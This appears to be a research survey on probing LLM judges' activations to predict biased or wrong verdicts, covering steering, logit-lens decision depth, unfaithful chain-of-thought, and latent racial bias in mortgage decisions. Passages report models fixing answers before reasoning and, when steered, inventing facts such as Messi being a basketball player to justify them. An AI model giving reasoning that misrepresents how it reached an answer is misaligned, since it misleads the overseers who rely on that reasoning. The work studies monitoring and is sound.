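
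Both studies trace real differences between texts, not surface cues, so they don't show whether a note about reviewers affects the grade by the same route as a real mistake. If the note changes the shared evaluation, a predictor that works for scores from 1 to 10 has a good chance of working for yes/no verdicts too. If it acts in an output branch, the predictor may fail when the answer format changes. Xu and colleagues' steering had its strongest effects in the last layers, where the output branches lie, but it also worked at layers 7 and 15. Repeating their experiment with another answer format would help distinguish these possibilities.

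### What a predictor gains from a causal direction

Whether an activation pattern causes biased scores matters little for predicting them, because prediction needs only a reliable association. Principal components of ordinary answers, which nobody has shown to affect the score, predicted lowered scores almost as well as the bias directions did. The steering tests also left out the discriminant directions, which supply half of the linear predictor's inputs. Most of the largest steering effects came from principal components of the differences within pairs, and the linear predictor doesn't use those components.

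The steering results give a reason to expect larger movements along the direction to produce larger score changes. In 97% of the settings, the scores moved steadily further as the steering strength increased. This fits the researchers' view that a score falls only when the input moves far enough along the direction. If that is right, the projection can help predict which answers lose points, as well as which contain a cue. This could be checked without new steering by testing whether, for a single cue, the answers that moved further along the direction lost more points. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

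A direction that causes the biased scores may also generalize better to new subjects than one that is only correlated with the scores, because it is part of how the judge computes them. The linear predictor's performance drops only modestly on unseen benchmarks, which is consistent with this, but its small number of learned weights could equally explain the result.

Even if a direction lowers scores, real faults as well as bias may trigger a warning based on it. Near the output, the direction probably reflects the score itself, so an answer can lie far along it simply because the answer is poor. An evaluator could try to correct scores automatically by subtracting the direction after each warning and scoring the answer again, but a false alarm might then raise a low grade that was deserved. Similarly, steering against self-preference overturned most of Llama's justified choices of its own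 summaries. The published tests don't measure how often automatic correction would raise deserved low grades.

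## How early can the warning come?

A warning can come before the verdict in two ways. A model computes each token in one pass through its layers, so a predictor that uses layer 10 can finish slightly before one that uses layer 31. If the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, a predictor that uses only activations from the prompt can also finish hundreds of tokens before the verdict. Predicting from an early layer mostly helps researchers understand how the bias forms, whereas a warning before the reasoning could save an evaluator time and money. Nearly all the evidence on judges is about layers.

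### Earlier in the layers

Xu and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier performs cue detection at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They also compared the two boundary directions that their predictor uses (discriminant and logistic regression):

| Layer | Cue detection (AUC) | Share of altered inputs unusually far from the unaltered ones | Separation by the discriminant | Cosine between the two boundary directions |
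|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 32% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 48% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 62% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 73% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 81% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 0.87 | 87% | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A classifier can detect most cues after less than a sixth of the forward pass. The last token needs only a few layers to pick up information from an added note. Detection is best at layers 10 and 15 and then declines. Xu and colleagues suggest that early layers register the wording of the cue and late layers represent its effect on the score. As support, they cite the last column, where the two methods' directions nearly coincide by layer 31 even though the methods optimise different things.

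The change from representing a cue's wording to representing its effect on the score can only be partial, because the last layer still contains a good deal of information about the cue itself. Unfavourable cues lower Llama's scores by 0.58 standard deviations on average. If the last layer contained only the coming score, and scores followed bell curves, it would separate altered from unaltered answers with an AUC of about 0.66, well below the measured 0.87.

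The directions may also agree more in later layers because more examples are available to fit them. Both methods use only the unusually distant altered inputs, which are much rarer at layer 5 than at layer 31. Directions fitted to fewer examples are noisier, which lowers their cosine similarity. Using only these distant inputs may also explain why the discriminant's separation keeps improving while cue detection gets worse, even though the two directions are almost identical by then.

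A better test would be to predict lowered scores from one layer at a time. If late layers represent the effect on the score, these predictions should keep improving after layer 15, while cue detection declines. The published outcome predictor combines projections from all 32 layers, so its accuracy doesn't show at which layer a lowered score becomes predictable, and it can't give a warning until the forward pass is over.

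### Where the verdict forms

Detecting a cue at layer 5 doesn't show that the judge has settled on a verdict by then. To find where the judge decides, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on the same two answers in both orders. They copied the last token's activations at one layer from the swapped run into the original run, then let the remaining layers run. If the verdict changes, the copied activations contain enough information to determine it.

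They repeated this at ten depths with 8 to 12 pairs of answers per judge. The causal decision depth is the shallowest depth at which copying changes the verdict for more than half the pairs. Its median was 58% of the way through the model, or around layer 19 of 32.

The researchers also used the logit lens to measure when the verdict becomes readable. This method applies the output step that normally follows the last layer to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. The lens first gave the final verdict at a median depth of 91%, or around layer 29 of 32. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, copying changed the verdict at an earlier depth than the lens could read it. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that middle layers can hold the decisive information in a form that later layers use but a linear read-out can't yet recover.

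A warning may be possible before either depth. The logit lens relies on the model's own output step, whereas a trained probe can learn how a particular layer represents the information. Copying changes only the last token, so if it happens too early, later layers can gather the original information again from the tokens of the two answers. The 58% depth therefore marks where the decisive information has reached the last token, and a probe on other tokens might find it sooner.

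The estimate is also coarse, because measuring at ten depths in a 32-layer model leaves gaps of about three layers. Position bias complicates the test too. A judge that picks the same slot in both orders gives the same verdict in both runs, so there is no difference in verdict for copying to change. This may be why two of the 41 judges never reached the required majority.

When a judge scores a single answer against a rubric, the decision forms later, at 90% to 100% of the model's depth. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because a single answer can't be swapped with another. The single-answer result is more relevant to Xu and colleagues' judges, which score one answer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, it would put the decision at about layer 29 or later.

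The steering experiments show that earlier layers can influence the score. Averaged over three ways of finding the direction, steering moved Llama's scores by 0.4 to 0.7 points in the middle layers. At layer 31 the effect rose to 1.75 points for the unfavourable majority note. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that steering affected the verdict more the later it was applied. An early layer therefore seems to contain influences on the score but not yet the score itself. A warning from layer 10 would predict how the later layers will respond to a cue, while one from layer 30 would be close to a direct reading of the score.

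An early-layer warning could still be useful. A judge processes the whole prompt one layer at a time, so stopping after layer 10 of 32 would skip more than two thirds of the computation. But the evaluator would then have no grade, and a one-number judgment takes little computation anyway. Correcting the score within the same pass is a more interesting possibility. Xu and colleagues subtracted bias directions to restore the original scores, which worked best between layers 20 and 29, so a warning at layer 15 would come early enough to trigger the correction. This would require a predictor that works without the later layers.

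### Earlier in the text

Xu and colleagues read the judge's activations just before it gives the score. By then the judge has processed the entire prompt, which is almost all the computation in this kind of judgment, so their predictor gives the evaluator extra information about the grade but saves almost no time.

An early warning would save more computation with a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. A judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning needs 500 further passes, one per token. If a probe could predict from the prompt, before the reasoning began, that a surface cue would distort the verdict, the evaluator could skip those passes and send the answer to a human or another judge.

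Yes/no questions provide evidence that some biases are predictable this early. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare two things, then asked the reverse question. One question was whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200, often arguing that the comparison makes little sense for places on different continents. Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the share with this kind of systematic inconsistency ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 13% for GPT-4o-mini.

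The researchers found that a model's lean towards yes or no depended on the type of question, such as which of two films came out later. They trained linear probes to predict how often Llama-3.3-70B would answer yes to each type, using its activations on the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The best probe read layer 44 at a colon in the prompt and explained 67% of the variance between question types on sets of questions left out of training.

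This resembles a judge that leans towards one slot for certain kinds of comparison, but the probe predicts an average tendency rather than the answer to an individual question. The test was also fairly lenient. The 33% is the best result from many combinations of layer and position, and some of the question sets are closely related. For example, a probe tested on the longitudes of American cities could have learned from the longitudes of American zip codes.

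Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted individual answers. They gave five small Gemma and Qwen models four yes/no tasks and took the activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Their probe was the difference between the average activations for prompts that led to "yes" and those that led to "no". The table gives averages over the five models:

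| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (percentage points) | AUC for the final answer | Range of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 9.4 | 0.91 | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.88 |

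Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often settle on an answer before reasoning, except where they need the reasoning to work it out. The results fit that exception only loosely. Reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logic, but the sports answers were much more predictable. On the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and also had the most predictable answers.

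A high AUC doesn't prove that the model's answer is already fixed. Most of the final answers are correct, so a probe that detects whether a sentence contains an anachronism will usually predict the model's answer too. Other tests give more direct evidence that the answer is fixed early. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Steering along the probe's direction often reversed answers, and the models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player.

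Even so, the reasoning can overturn an early answer. On the anachronism task, where the early predictions had been almost perfect, Cox and colleagues inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, and the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers. A warning given before the reasoning would miss any distortion that arises while the judge is writing.

That may be a bigger problem for models trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues repeated the test on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was much lower than for the other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suspect such models work out most of their answers during the reasoning. Many of the strongest judges in late 2026 can reason this way, so results from small models without this training may overstate how early a warning could come.

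### Warnings during the reasoning

A predictor can update its forecast as the model writes, instead of using only the prompt or the final token. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used activations at the ends of paragraphs to predict whether the next intermediate answer to a mathematics problem would be correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, the prediction worked before the model had written the answer and became more accurate as the answer approached. An evaluator who acted on an earlier prediction would therefore save time but lose accuracy.

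Other designs monitor the model continuously. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a probe forecasts properties of the final output, such as whether it will be harmful, from everything the model has processed so far. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a probe that classifies each sentence of the reasoning by whether the model has no guess yet, a provisional guess or its final answer. The probe uses only the current sentence and a few before it, so it can run while the model is still writing. For a judge, a natural time to check for bias would be when it reaches its final answer, since further reasoning is less likely to change the verdict.

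None of these studies predicts a judge's grade. The closest result on judges is a single figure from Mukherjee and Sitaram, who list a "CoT pre-commit" rate of about 0.80 among the judges' faults. This is apparently the share of verdicts settled before the judge writes its reasoning. If so, most verdicts may be predictable from the prompt, but a probe might still be unable to tell which ones a surface cue has distorted.

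Behavioural evidence also suggests that some distortion begins early. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries while changing only the source labels. False labels substantially affected the judges' choices and explanations, as did credible-looking badges that contained no information. The judges were much less sensitive to the labels when they had to write down evidence for each criterion before scoring and couldn't edit those notes later. The researchers didn't examine activations, but the result suggests that the instructions affect when a verdict forms. If so, a probe trained under one procedure might fail under another.

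Testing early warnings on judges would require only a modest change to Xu and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could record the activations at the end of the prompt, let the judge reason and score, and then check whether the cue lowered the score. They would need several runs per answer, because a reasoning model usually picks its words partly at random and may reach different scores from the same prompt. If a note lowers an answer's score in 60% of runs, even a perfect predictor couldn't identify those runs from the prompt. The predictor should therefore estimate how often the score falls, much as Arcuschin and colleagues' probe estimated how often Llama would answer yes.

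## Can activations reveal a wrong verdict when no particular bias is suspected?

The predictors so far depend on a known cue, which the researchers planted or, in the case of answer order, swapped. Often an evaluator has no cue in mind and wants to know which verdicts are wrong. To find them, researchers collect pairs of answers for which people have chosen the better one, record the judge's activations on each pair, and train a probe to predict the human choice from those activations. On a new pair, the judge's verdict may be wrong if the probe favors the answer the judge rejected or if its probability is close to 50%.

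A warning of the first kind is useful only if the probe is more accurate than the judge. When they disagree about a pair, exactly one of them matches the human label. If both are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of the disagreements, so choosing the probe's verdict is no better than choosing at random. Most researchers therefore test whether a probe can be more accurate than the judge whose activations it reads. Human labels are imperfect too. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that two people agree only about 65% of the time on MT-Bench.

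### Probes that compete with the judge

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) make two copies of the prompt, one ending with the statement that Choice 1 is the better answer and the other with the statement that Choice 2 is. They record the activations at the last token of each copy and subtract the average over all copies with the same ending, which removes the effect of the words "1" and "2". The remaining difference between the two copies' activations should mostly reflect which verdict fits the answers.

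Two probes turn these differences into a verdict. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on human choices. The unsupervised probe uses no labels. It takes the first principal component of the differences, on the assumption that they vary most with how well the verdict fits, but someone still has to establish which end of the component means "Choice 1". On MT-Bench, both probes beat ordinary prompting, with F1 scores of about 0.8. F1 is an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

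The researchers also tested models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters on six datasets about text quality and common sense. The unsupervised probe beat prompting for every model except the smallest. Within a model family, a probe on a small model almost always beat a much larger model that answered the question directly. The judges apparently don't rely on the directions these probes find. When the researchers removed a probe's direction at every layer, the judge's F1 on MT-Bench changed by at most 0.03.

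Lai, Zheng and colleagues (*Beyond the Surface*, 2025) improve single-answer scores without such a probe. They noticed that scores from the middle and upper layers often agree with human scores better than scores from the last layer do. Their method, LAGER, therefore measures at many layers how strongly the model favours each possible score, combines these measurements, and takes the expected score. On three benchmarks, LAGER improved the rank correlation with human scores by up to 7.5% over the best alternative.

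The usual way of getting a score also discards information. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had judges score the same answers ten times with random sampling. The most stable judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and some only 40% to 50%. Ties were also common. On a five-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B scored the better answer higher in 50% of pairs and tied the two answers in about 43%.

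They compared three alternatives: the expected score under the judge's probabilities, the probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is good, and a probe. Over ten pairwise benchmarks, the probe helped most where the judge's output probabilities were poor. For Qwen3-14B, the expected score picked the better answer 64% of the time, ordinary ten-point scores 74% and the probe 78%. For Phi-4, the expected score reached 80%, and the probe did no better. The probes were trained without human labels. One set of labels came from GPT-4's ratings, and in the other, a strong model's answers always counted as better than a weak model's. A warning from a probe trained on the second set might mean only that an answer resembles a weak model's work.

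*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model's labels. Its system, INSPECTOR, trains probes on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict the scores that the much larger DeepSeek-V3 gives to solutions of mathematics and science problems. It searches over layers, ways of pooling the tokens, and types of classifier. On the MATH benchmark, prompting Qwen3-1.7B to separate logically sound solutions from unsound ones gave an F1 of 51%, while the probe reached 84%. Predicting the exact score from 1 to 5 was harder, with a typical F1 of 50% to 60%.

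Some of these figures rest on very few examples because the researchers balanced the data by keeping only as many examples of each score as the rarest score had. For fluency on GSM8K, this left 85 solutions, 17 of them for testing. Such a probe can substitute for a large judge using less compute, but it also learns the large judge's biases.

### A large gap on misleading pairs

Mukherjee and Sitaram use human labels and a much larger set of judges. Their main test is the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where each pair has one answer that follows the instruction and one that looks better but doesn't. Fifty open-weight judges chose the right answer 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both answer orders lowered this to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden the judges' preference for long answers. About 72% of the judges scored below chance, although their median accuracy on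 the easy pairs was 89%.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe on each judge. The first uses the logit lens to get one number per layer for the judge's preference between the two answers, so the probe for a 40-layer judge has only 41 learned values. The second compresses the activations to 48 principal components. Both probes average their readings over the two answer orders. On pairs outside the training data, the lens probe was right 75.8% of the time and the activation probe 84.6%.

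A judge with these average figures would be wrong in at least 78% of its disagreements with the activation probe, leaving ties aside. The probe is wrong on 15.4% of pairs, so the judge can be right and the probe wrong on at most 15.4% of pairs. Because the probe is 39 percentage points more accurate, the share of pairs where the probe is right and the judge is wrong must be 39 points larger.

But a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on these pairs. The worse answer in each pair is meant to be more attractive on the surface, and the simplest way to do that is to make it longer. A judge's activations contain information about length, so a probe could reach about 80% accuracy by learning this rule and nothing about quality.

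### What remains without length

To test this explanation, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed nine surface features from the activations before training the probes. These include length, position, and formatting such as lists, headers and bold text. Suppose one number in the activations rises by 0.3 on average for every 100 extra words in the first answer. If the first answer is 200 words longer than the second, the method subtracts 0.6 from that number, and the probe uses only what remains. Removing all nine features lowered the activation probe's accuracy from 84.6% to 68.6% and the lens probe's from 75.8% to 61.0%. On the four benchmarks where the researchers also tested removing length alone, length accounted for nearly all of the drop.

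In the next control, the researchers shuffled the human labels at random and retrained the probes to check whether the procedure itself produces accuracy above chance, for instance because information leaks from the training pairs to the test pairs. Accuracy was 50.7% for the activation probe and 50.0% for the lens probe, so there is no sign of a leak. The probe trained on the true labels was more accurate than the one trained on shuffled labels for all 50 judges.

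They also tested a subset of pairs balanced for length, where preferring short answers should no longer help. The probe was right on 68.4% of these pairs, and the order-averaged verdict was right on 48.2%. This check doesn't depend on subtracting anything, and the probe's accuracy is close to the 68.6% above.

The accuracy that remains after the subtraction is good evidence that the activations contain information about more than length, but the exact figure is uncertain. The subtraction removes only linear relationships, and the effects of unmeasured features, such as a confident tone, may remain. It can also remove real information about quality when quality and length are correlated.

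The probe also learns from human labels for this benchmark, unlike the judge, and these controls don't remove that advantage. In a separate comparison, the order-averaged verdict scored 45.4%, a reader limited to the final layer 58.2% and the full lens probe 73.8%. If the final-layer reader learned from the same labels, as seems likely, the labels alone account for about 13 points of the probe's lead over the verdict and the earlier layers for about 16 more.

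Results from Maiya and colleagues suggest that such probes learn more than a rule about length. They trained probes only on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and tested them on the adversarial ones, so the probes could not have learned that the longer answer is usually wrong in the adversarial pairs. For Llama-3.1-70B, both prompting and probes were less accurate on the adversarial pairs, but the probes' accuracy fell less on all but one subset.

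### Predicting where a probe will help

The gain is much smaller on most other benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram try to predict its size with the surface-confound score, which is how accurately answer length alone predicts the human label. They compute it by training a classifier on the lengths alone and testing it on held-out pairs. A score of 0.5 means that length does not help predict the label. The score can be high whether people prefer longer or shorter answers, because the classifier learns the direction from the labels.

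The table gives the average accuracy of the 50 judges and their probes:

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, order-averaged | Lens probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
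| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The lens probe beats the single-order verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 0.12 on average. The gain is generally larger on benchmarks with higher surface-confound scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A random ordering would produce a correlation this strong about 0.5% of the time. The correlation also holds after accounting for the judges' accuracy, and it stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out.

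Some of the gain comes from averaging the two orders, which needs no probe. Compared with the order-averaged verdict, the lens probe gains 0.30 on LLMBar and 0.16 on RewardBench 2, but only about 0.05 on the next two benchmarks and almost nothing on the rest, with slightly worse results on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. So on half of the benchmarks, when the probe disagrees with the order-averaged verdict, it is right only about half the time. The researchers suggest using a probe only where the surface-confound score is at least about 0.75, and rechecking that threshold in new settings.

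The correlation would be high even if the probes learned only length. When length predicts the label well, a probe that reads length from the activations will beat a judge that prefers the wrong length. A better test would compare the surface-confound score with the gain that remains after removing surface features. Results on the two benchmarks with the highest surface-confound scores don't suggest that this gain rises with the score. After the removal, the activation probe stays 0.18 above its shuffled counterpart on LLMBar and about 0.09 above it on RewardBench 2, where length predicts the label far better.

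Length alone also outperforms both probes on RewardBench 2 and the lens probe on LLMBar. Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that a length rule makes a poor judge because it needs labels from the benchmark it scores and fails wherever length is uninformative. Their second run predicted the gains even better, with a correlation of 0.95, but it used the same eight benchmarks. It therefore shows that the measurements are stable, but not whether the score would work on a new benchmark.

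The probe can be used without naming a cue, but its largest gains come where length is strongly tied to the label. In those cases, the evaluator would already have had reason to suspect length from the surface-confound score. This limits what the probe offers to an evaluator who starts with no particular bias in mind.

The lack of a gain on JudgeBench may be specific to the lens probes. Girrbach and colleagues report that a probe on Qwen3-14B reaches an accuracy of about 0.90 on that benchmark, compared with 0.61 for the model's own ten-point scores. Qwen3-14B is also one of the 50 judges whose lens probes average 0.54. That average includes much weaker models, and the two groups trained their probes on different data, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap.

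### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge that scores a single answer can't favour the longer or the first of two. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore expected activations to offer no advantage in this setting, and they tested this on two benchmarks in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha. Each supplied 80 human scores based on a rubric. On Samiksha, the average rank correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges' scores and 0.017 for the probe's. On Pariksha, it was 0.013 for the judges' scores and −0.053 for the probe's.

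The activations gave no advantage, as predicted, but the test is weak. The judges' scores were unrelated to the human scores, so the researchers couldn't study a competent judge with no surface cue to mislead it, as they had intended. The judges may have been unable to do the task, or the human scores may have been too noisy, and either would give the same result.

LAGER appears to contradict this result, since it improves single-answer scores by using earlier layers. The two researchers list four differences between the settings: pairs or single answers, misleading or ordinary material, a trained probe or an aggregation without training, and what each method is meant to read. The first difference applies to their pairwise experiments but can't explain the rubric result, which also concerns single answers. Their broader explanation is that activations help whenever the error enters at the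 output stage, where the model turns its internal state into a verdict. Such an error can come from a surface cue or from badly calibrated probabilities for the possible scores, and LAGER may correct the second kind.

Gemma 3's fluency scores in Haldar and colleagues' study look like an error of that kind. Experts gave 86% of the summaries a median fluency score of 5, but the model matched the expert score on only 13% of them, usually because it scored lower. It still tended to rank the better summaries higher. The rubric may have contributed, since it penalised capitalisation errors and all the summaries were in lower case.

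The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement with expert scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For fluency, alpha was −0.42 for Gemma's own scores and 0.56 for a probe on its activations. Much of that gain probably comes from the probe learning that experts rarely deduct points. To check for this, the researchers also fitted Gemma's scores to the expert scores, which corrects the scale without using activations. This improved Gemma's agreement with the experts, but the probe's was still higher. For coherence, where the mismatch was less extreme, alpha was 0.50 for Gemma's own scores and 0.68 for the probe. For consistency, Gemma's own scores agreed better with the experts than the probe did, with an alpha of 0.64 compared with 0.56.

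These results support the idea of an output-stage error and show that a probe can help without a pair of answers to compare. But the explanation is an incomplete guide for evaluators, because the surface-confound score covers only one source of output error, and no comparable test would identify the others before anyone trains a probe.

### Withholding doubtful verdicts

An evaluator can also use a probe's confidence for abstention, which means withholding the least certain verdicts and sending them to a person. Coverage is the share of verdicts that the evaluator keeps, and risk is the share of kept verdicts that are wrong. If confidence is informative, risk falls as coverage falls.

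Mukherjee and Sitaram summarise the trade-off in one number, the risk–coverage AUC, which is different from the AUC in earlier sections. It appears to be, judging from their figures, the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. Suppose four verdicts, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Keeping the top one, two, three or all four gives accuracies of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, which average 0.85. If the second verdict were the wrong one instead, the average would drop to 0.73, even though three of the four would still be right.

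On LLMBar, the probe's confidence identifies wrong verdicts better than the judge's own margin, which is the gap between its preferences for the two answers. The probe scores 0.822 and the margin 0.431. The judge is less accurate on the pairs where its margin is largest, so withholding its uncertain verdicts lowers the accuracy of the rest.

Most of the 0.39 gain comes from the lens probe's higher accuracy rather than from recognising doubtful cases. Without any abstention, the probe is right on 75.8% of the pairs and the judge on 45.6%, which accounts for 0.30 of the gain. The other 0.09 comes from the order in which the two methods would withhold cases. Because the comparison replaces the judge's verdicts with the probe's, it doesn't show how well the probe's confidence would work as a warning for an evaluator who keeps the judge's verdicts.

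The probe's gain over the judge's margin is 0.18 on RewardBench 2 and at most 0.06 on the other benchmarks. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probe does slightly worse than the margin.

When the evaluator keeps only the most confident quarter of the cases, accuracy reaches 0.91 to 0.98. This range is very unlikely to hold for all eight benchmarks. The researchers also measured the largest share of cases that could be decided automatically with at least 90% precision. That share was 100% on RewardBench 2 and 88% on the easy part of RewardBench, but zero on what they call the hard subjective sets. On those sets, abstention protects the evaluator by sending every case to people, which saves no work.

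### Moving a probe to a new judge or benchmark

All these gains require human labels for the material being judged. To test whether labels used with some judges help with another, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a lens probe on 49 judges and applied it to the remaining one. On LLMBar, the probe's accuracy was 0.08 higher than that of the new judge's own verdicts, and it beat those verdicts for 78% of the judges. The probe did not improve accuracy on JudgeBench (−0.01) or RewardBench 2 (−0.03).

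Even the gain on LLMBar is about what an evaluator would get by reversing every verdict. The order-averaged verdicts are right 45.6% of the time, so reversing them all would raise accuracy to 54.4%, an improvement of 0.09. The transferred probe may have learned little more than that judges are usually wrong on this benchmark. A version of the probe that also used the answers' lengths gained 0.32, but the researchers attribute most of that to length and don't count it as evidence about activations.

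Moving a probe to another benchmark is riskier. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 without new labels lost 0.29 in accuracy. If this is relative to the judges' verdicts, as in the other comparisons, the probe was right less than 40% of the time. Accuracy that far below chance suggests that the probe learned a rule that favors wrong answers on the new benchmark, possibly a preference for short answers. When the researchers trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, the probe beat the verdict only once. A version that pooled the training data gained 0.03 on datasets it had not seen.

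INSPECTOR's probes also have difficulty transferring between benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained them on one mathematics benchmark and tested them on another. For separating good solutions from bad ones with Qwen3-1.7B, F1 fell from 72–93% within a single benchmark to 24–63% across the two, although Li and colleagues describe their results on this task as comparable.

Probes trained without labels seem to transfer better to new datasets. Maiya and colleagues trained their supervised and unsupervised probes on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. F1 ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 for the supervised probe and from 0.70 to 0.99 for the unsupervised one. The unsupervised results hardly depended on the training data. On news summaries, F1 was 0.77 whichever of the other five datasets the probe was trained on. Without labels, a probe can't learn that short answers win on a particular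 benchmark. But none of the datasets was designed to mislead the judge.

A supervised probe requires someone to label a sample of the new material, and even then it may not improve accuracy. In one experiment with four judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram used 256 human labels per benchmark. The probe raised average accuracy on LLMBar from 0.437 to 0.774, left it almost unchanged on JudgeBench, and lowered it on the safety benchmark PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.667 to 0.592.

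## Does the signal show unfairness, or only that the judge noticed a cue?

An evaluator can check a probe's predicted preference against human choices, but a warning of bias is harder to check. The judge may have noticed a cue without using it, used it for good reason, or preferred an answer that really was better. In all these cases, the activations can contain a clear signal even though the verdict is fair.

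### A cue that the judge registers and ignores

In Xu and colleagues' data, detecting a cue was much easier than predicting a lowered score (an AUC of 0.97 against 0.82 to 0.87), because the judge often registers a cue without changing the score. Emotional wording, for example, hardly changed Llama's scores. An evaluator who used a cue detector as a bias alarm would get warnings for most emotionally worded answers, and most of those warnings would probably be false.

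Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), at the Bank of England, studied a starker case in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. Their models decide on mortgage applications instead of grading answers, but the design also uses matched pairs. They wrote 1,500 pairs of fictional applications. The two applications in each pair have the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differ only in the applicant's name. One name comes from a list of 15 associated with Black Americans and the other from a list of 15 associated with White Americans. The main model, Gemma-3-12B, could answer only A for approval or B for denial.

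The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. The margin between the two possible answers did not differ significantly by race either.

The activations at the last token still depended on the name. The mean difference within pairs (Black-associated minus White-associated) grew in length from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal, then suppresses it at the end as a kind of fail-safe.

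Both conclusions are open to doubt. The difference is about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew only about as fast as the activations did. The final drop may come from a standard rescaling step, which the paper's software library normally applies to the last layer's activations before returning them. The two members of a pair are slightly less alike in the last layer than before it, which fits rescaling better than suppression.

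To test whether the racial difference in activations could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. Adding 40 times the average difference at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Subtracting it had little effect on applicants with Black-associated names, whether the model had approved or denied them, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the denials.

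Adding the difference from layer 46 in the late layers had no effect, but adding ten times that difference at layer 24 reversed every approval. The researchers infer that late layers still hold racial information that could change a decision, although the model no longer uses it there.

As a control, the researchers used differences between the judge's activations for names from the same racial group. These reversed far fewer decisions, but the control is less convincing than it looks. The differences were also much shorter, and the researchers multiplied them by the same factors, so they changed the activations less.

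The other two models also approved both groups at similar rates and had a growing internal difference, but steering gave mixed results. In Qwen2.5-14B, it worked best on applicants with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made the output incoherent and didn't reliably reverse decisions.

The push was forty times a difference of 1%, or about 40% of the activation's own size, which is far more than any name contributes. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma holds information about race that could change a decision if something magnified it, but not that race influenced any of the decisions in the original 1,500 pairs.

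That latent sensitivity is still a risk, because a different prompt might magnify it. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second model search for underwriting instructions that would open a racial gap without openly asking for one. With the most successful prompt from four searches, the underwriting model approved 37.6% of new applicants with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. But that prompt included an instruction to consider names, and so did the runner-up. The two prompts that didn't mention names produced gaps of about 8 and 2 percentage points.

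A probe that detects the racial difference would probably give similar readings under the original prompt and the unfair ones. It could help an evaluator decide how thoroughly to test a model before using it, but it couldn't identify the unfair decisions.

### A cue that is also evidence

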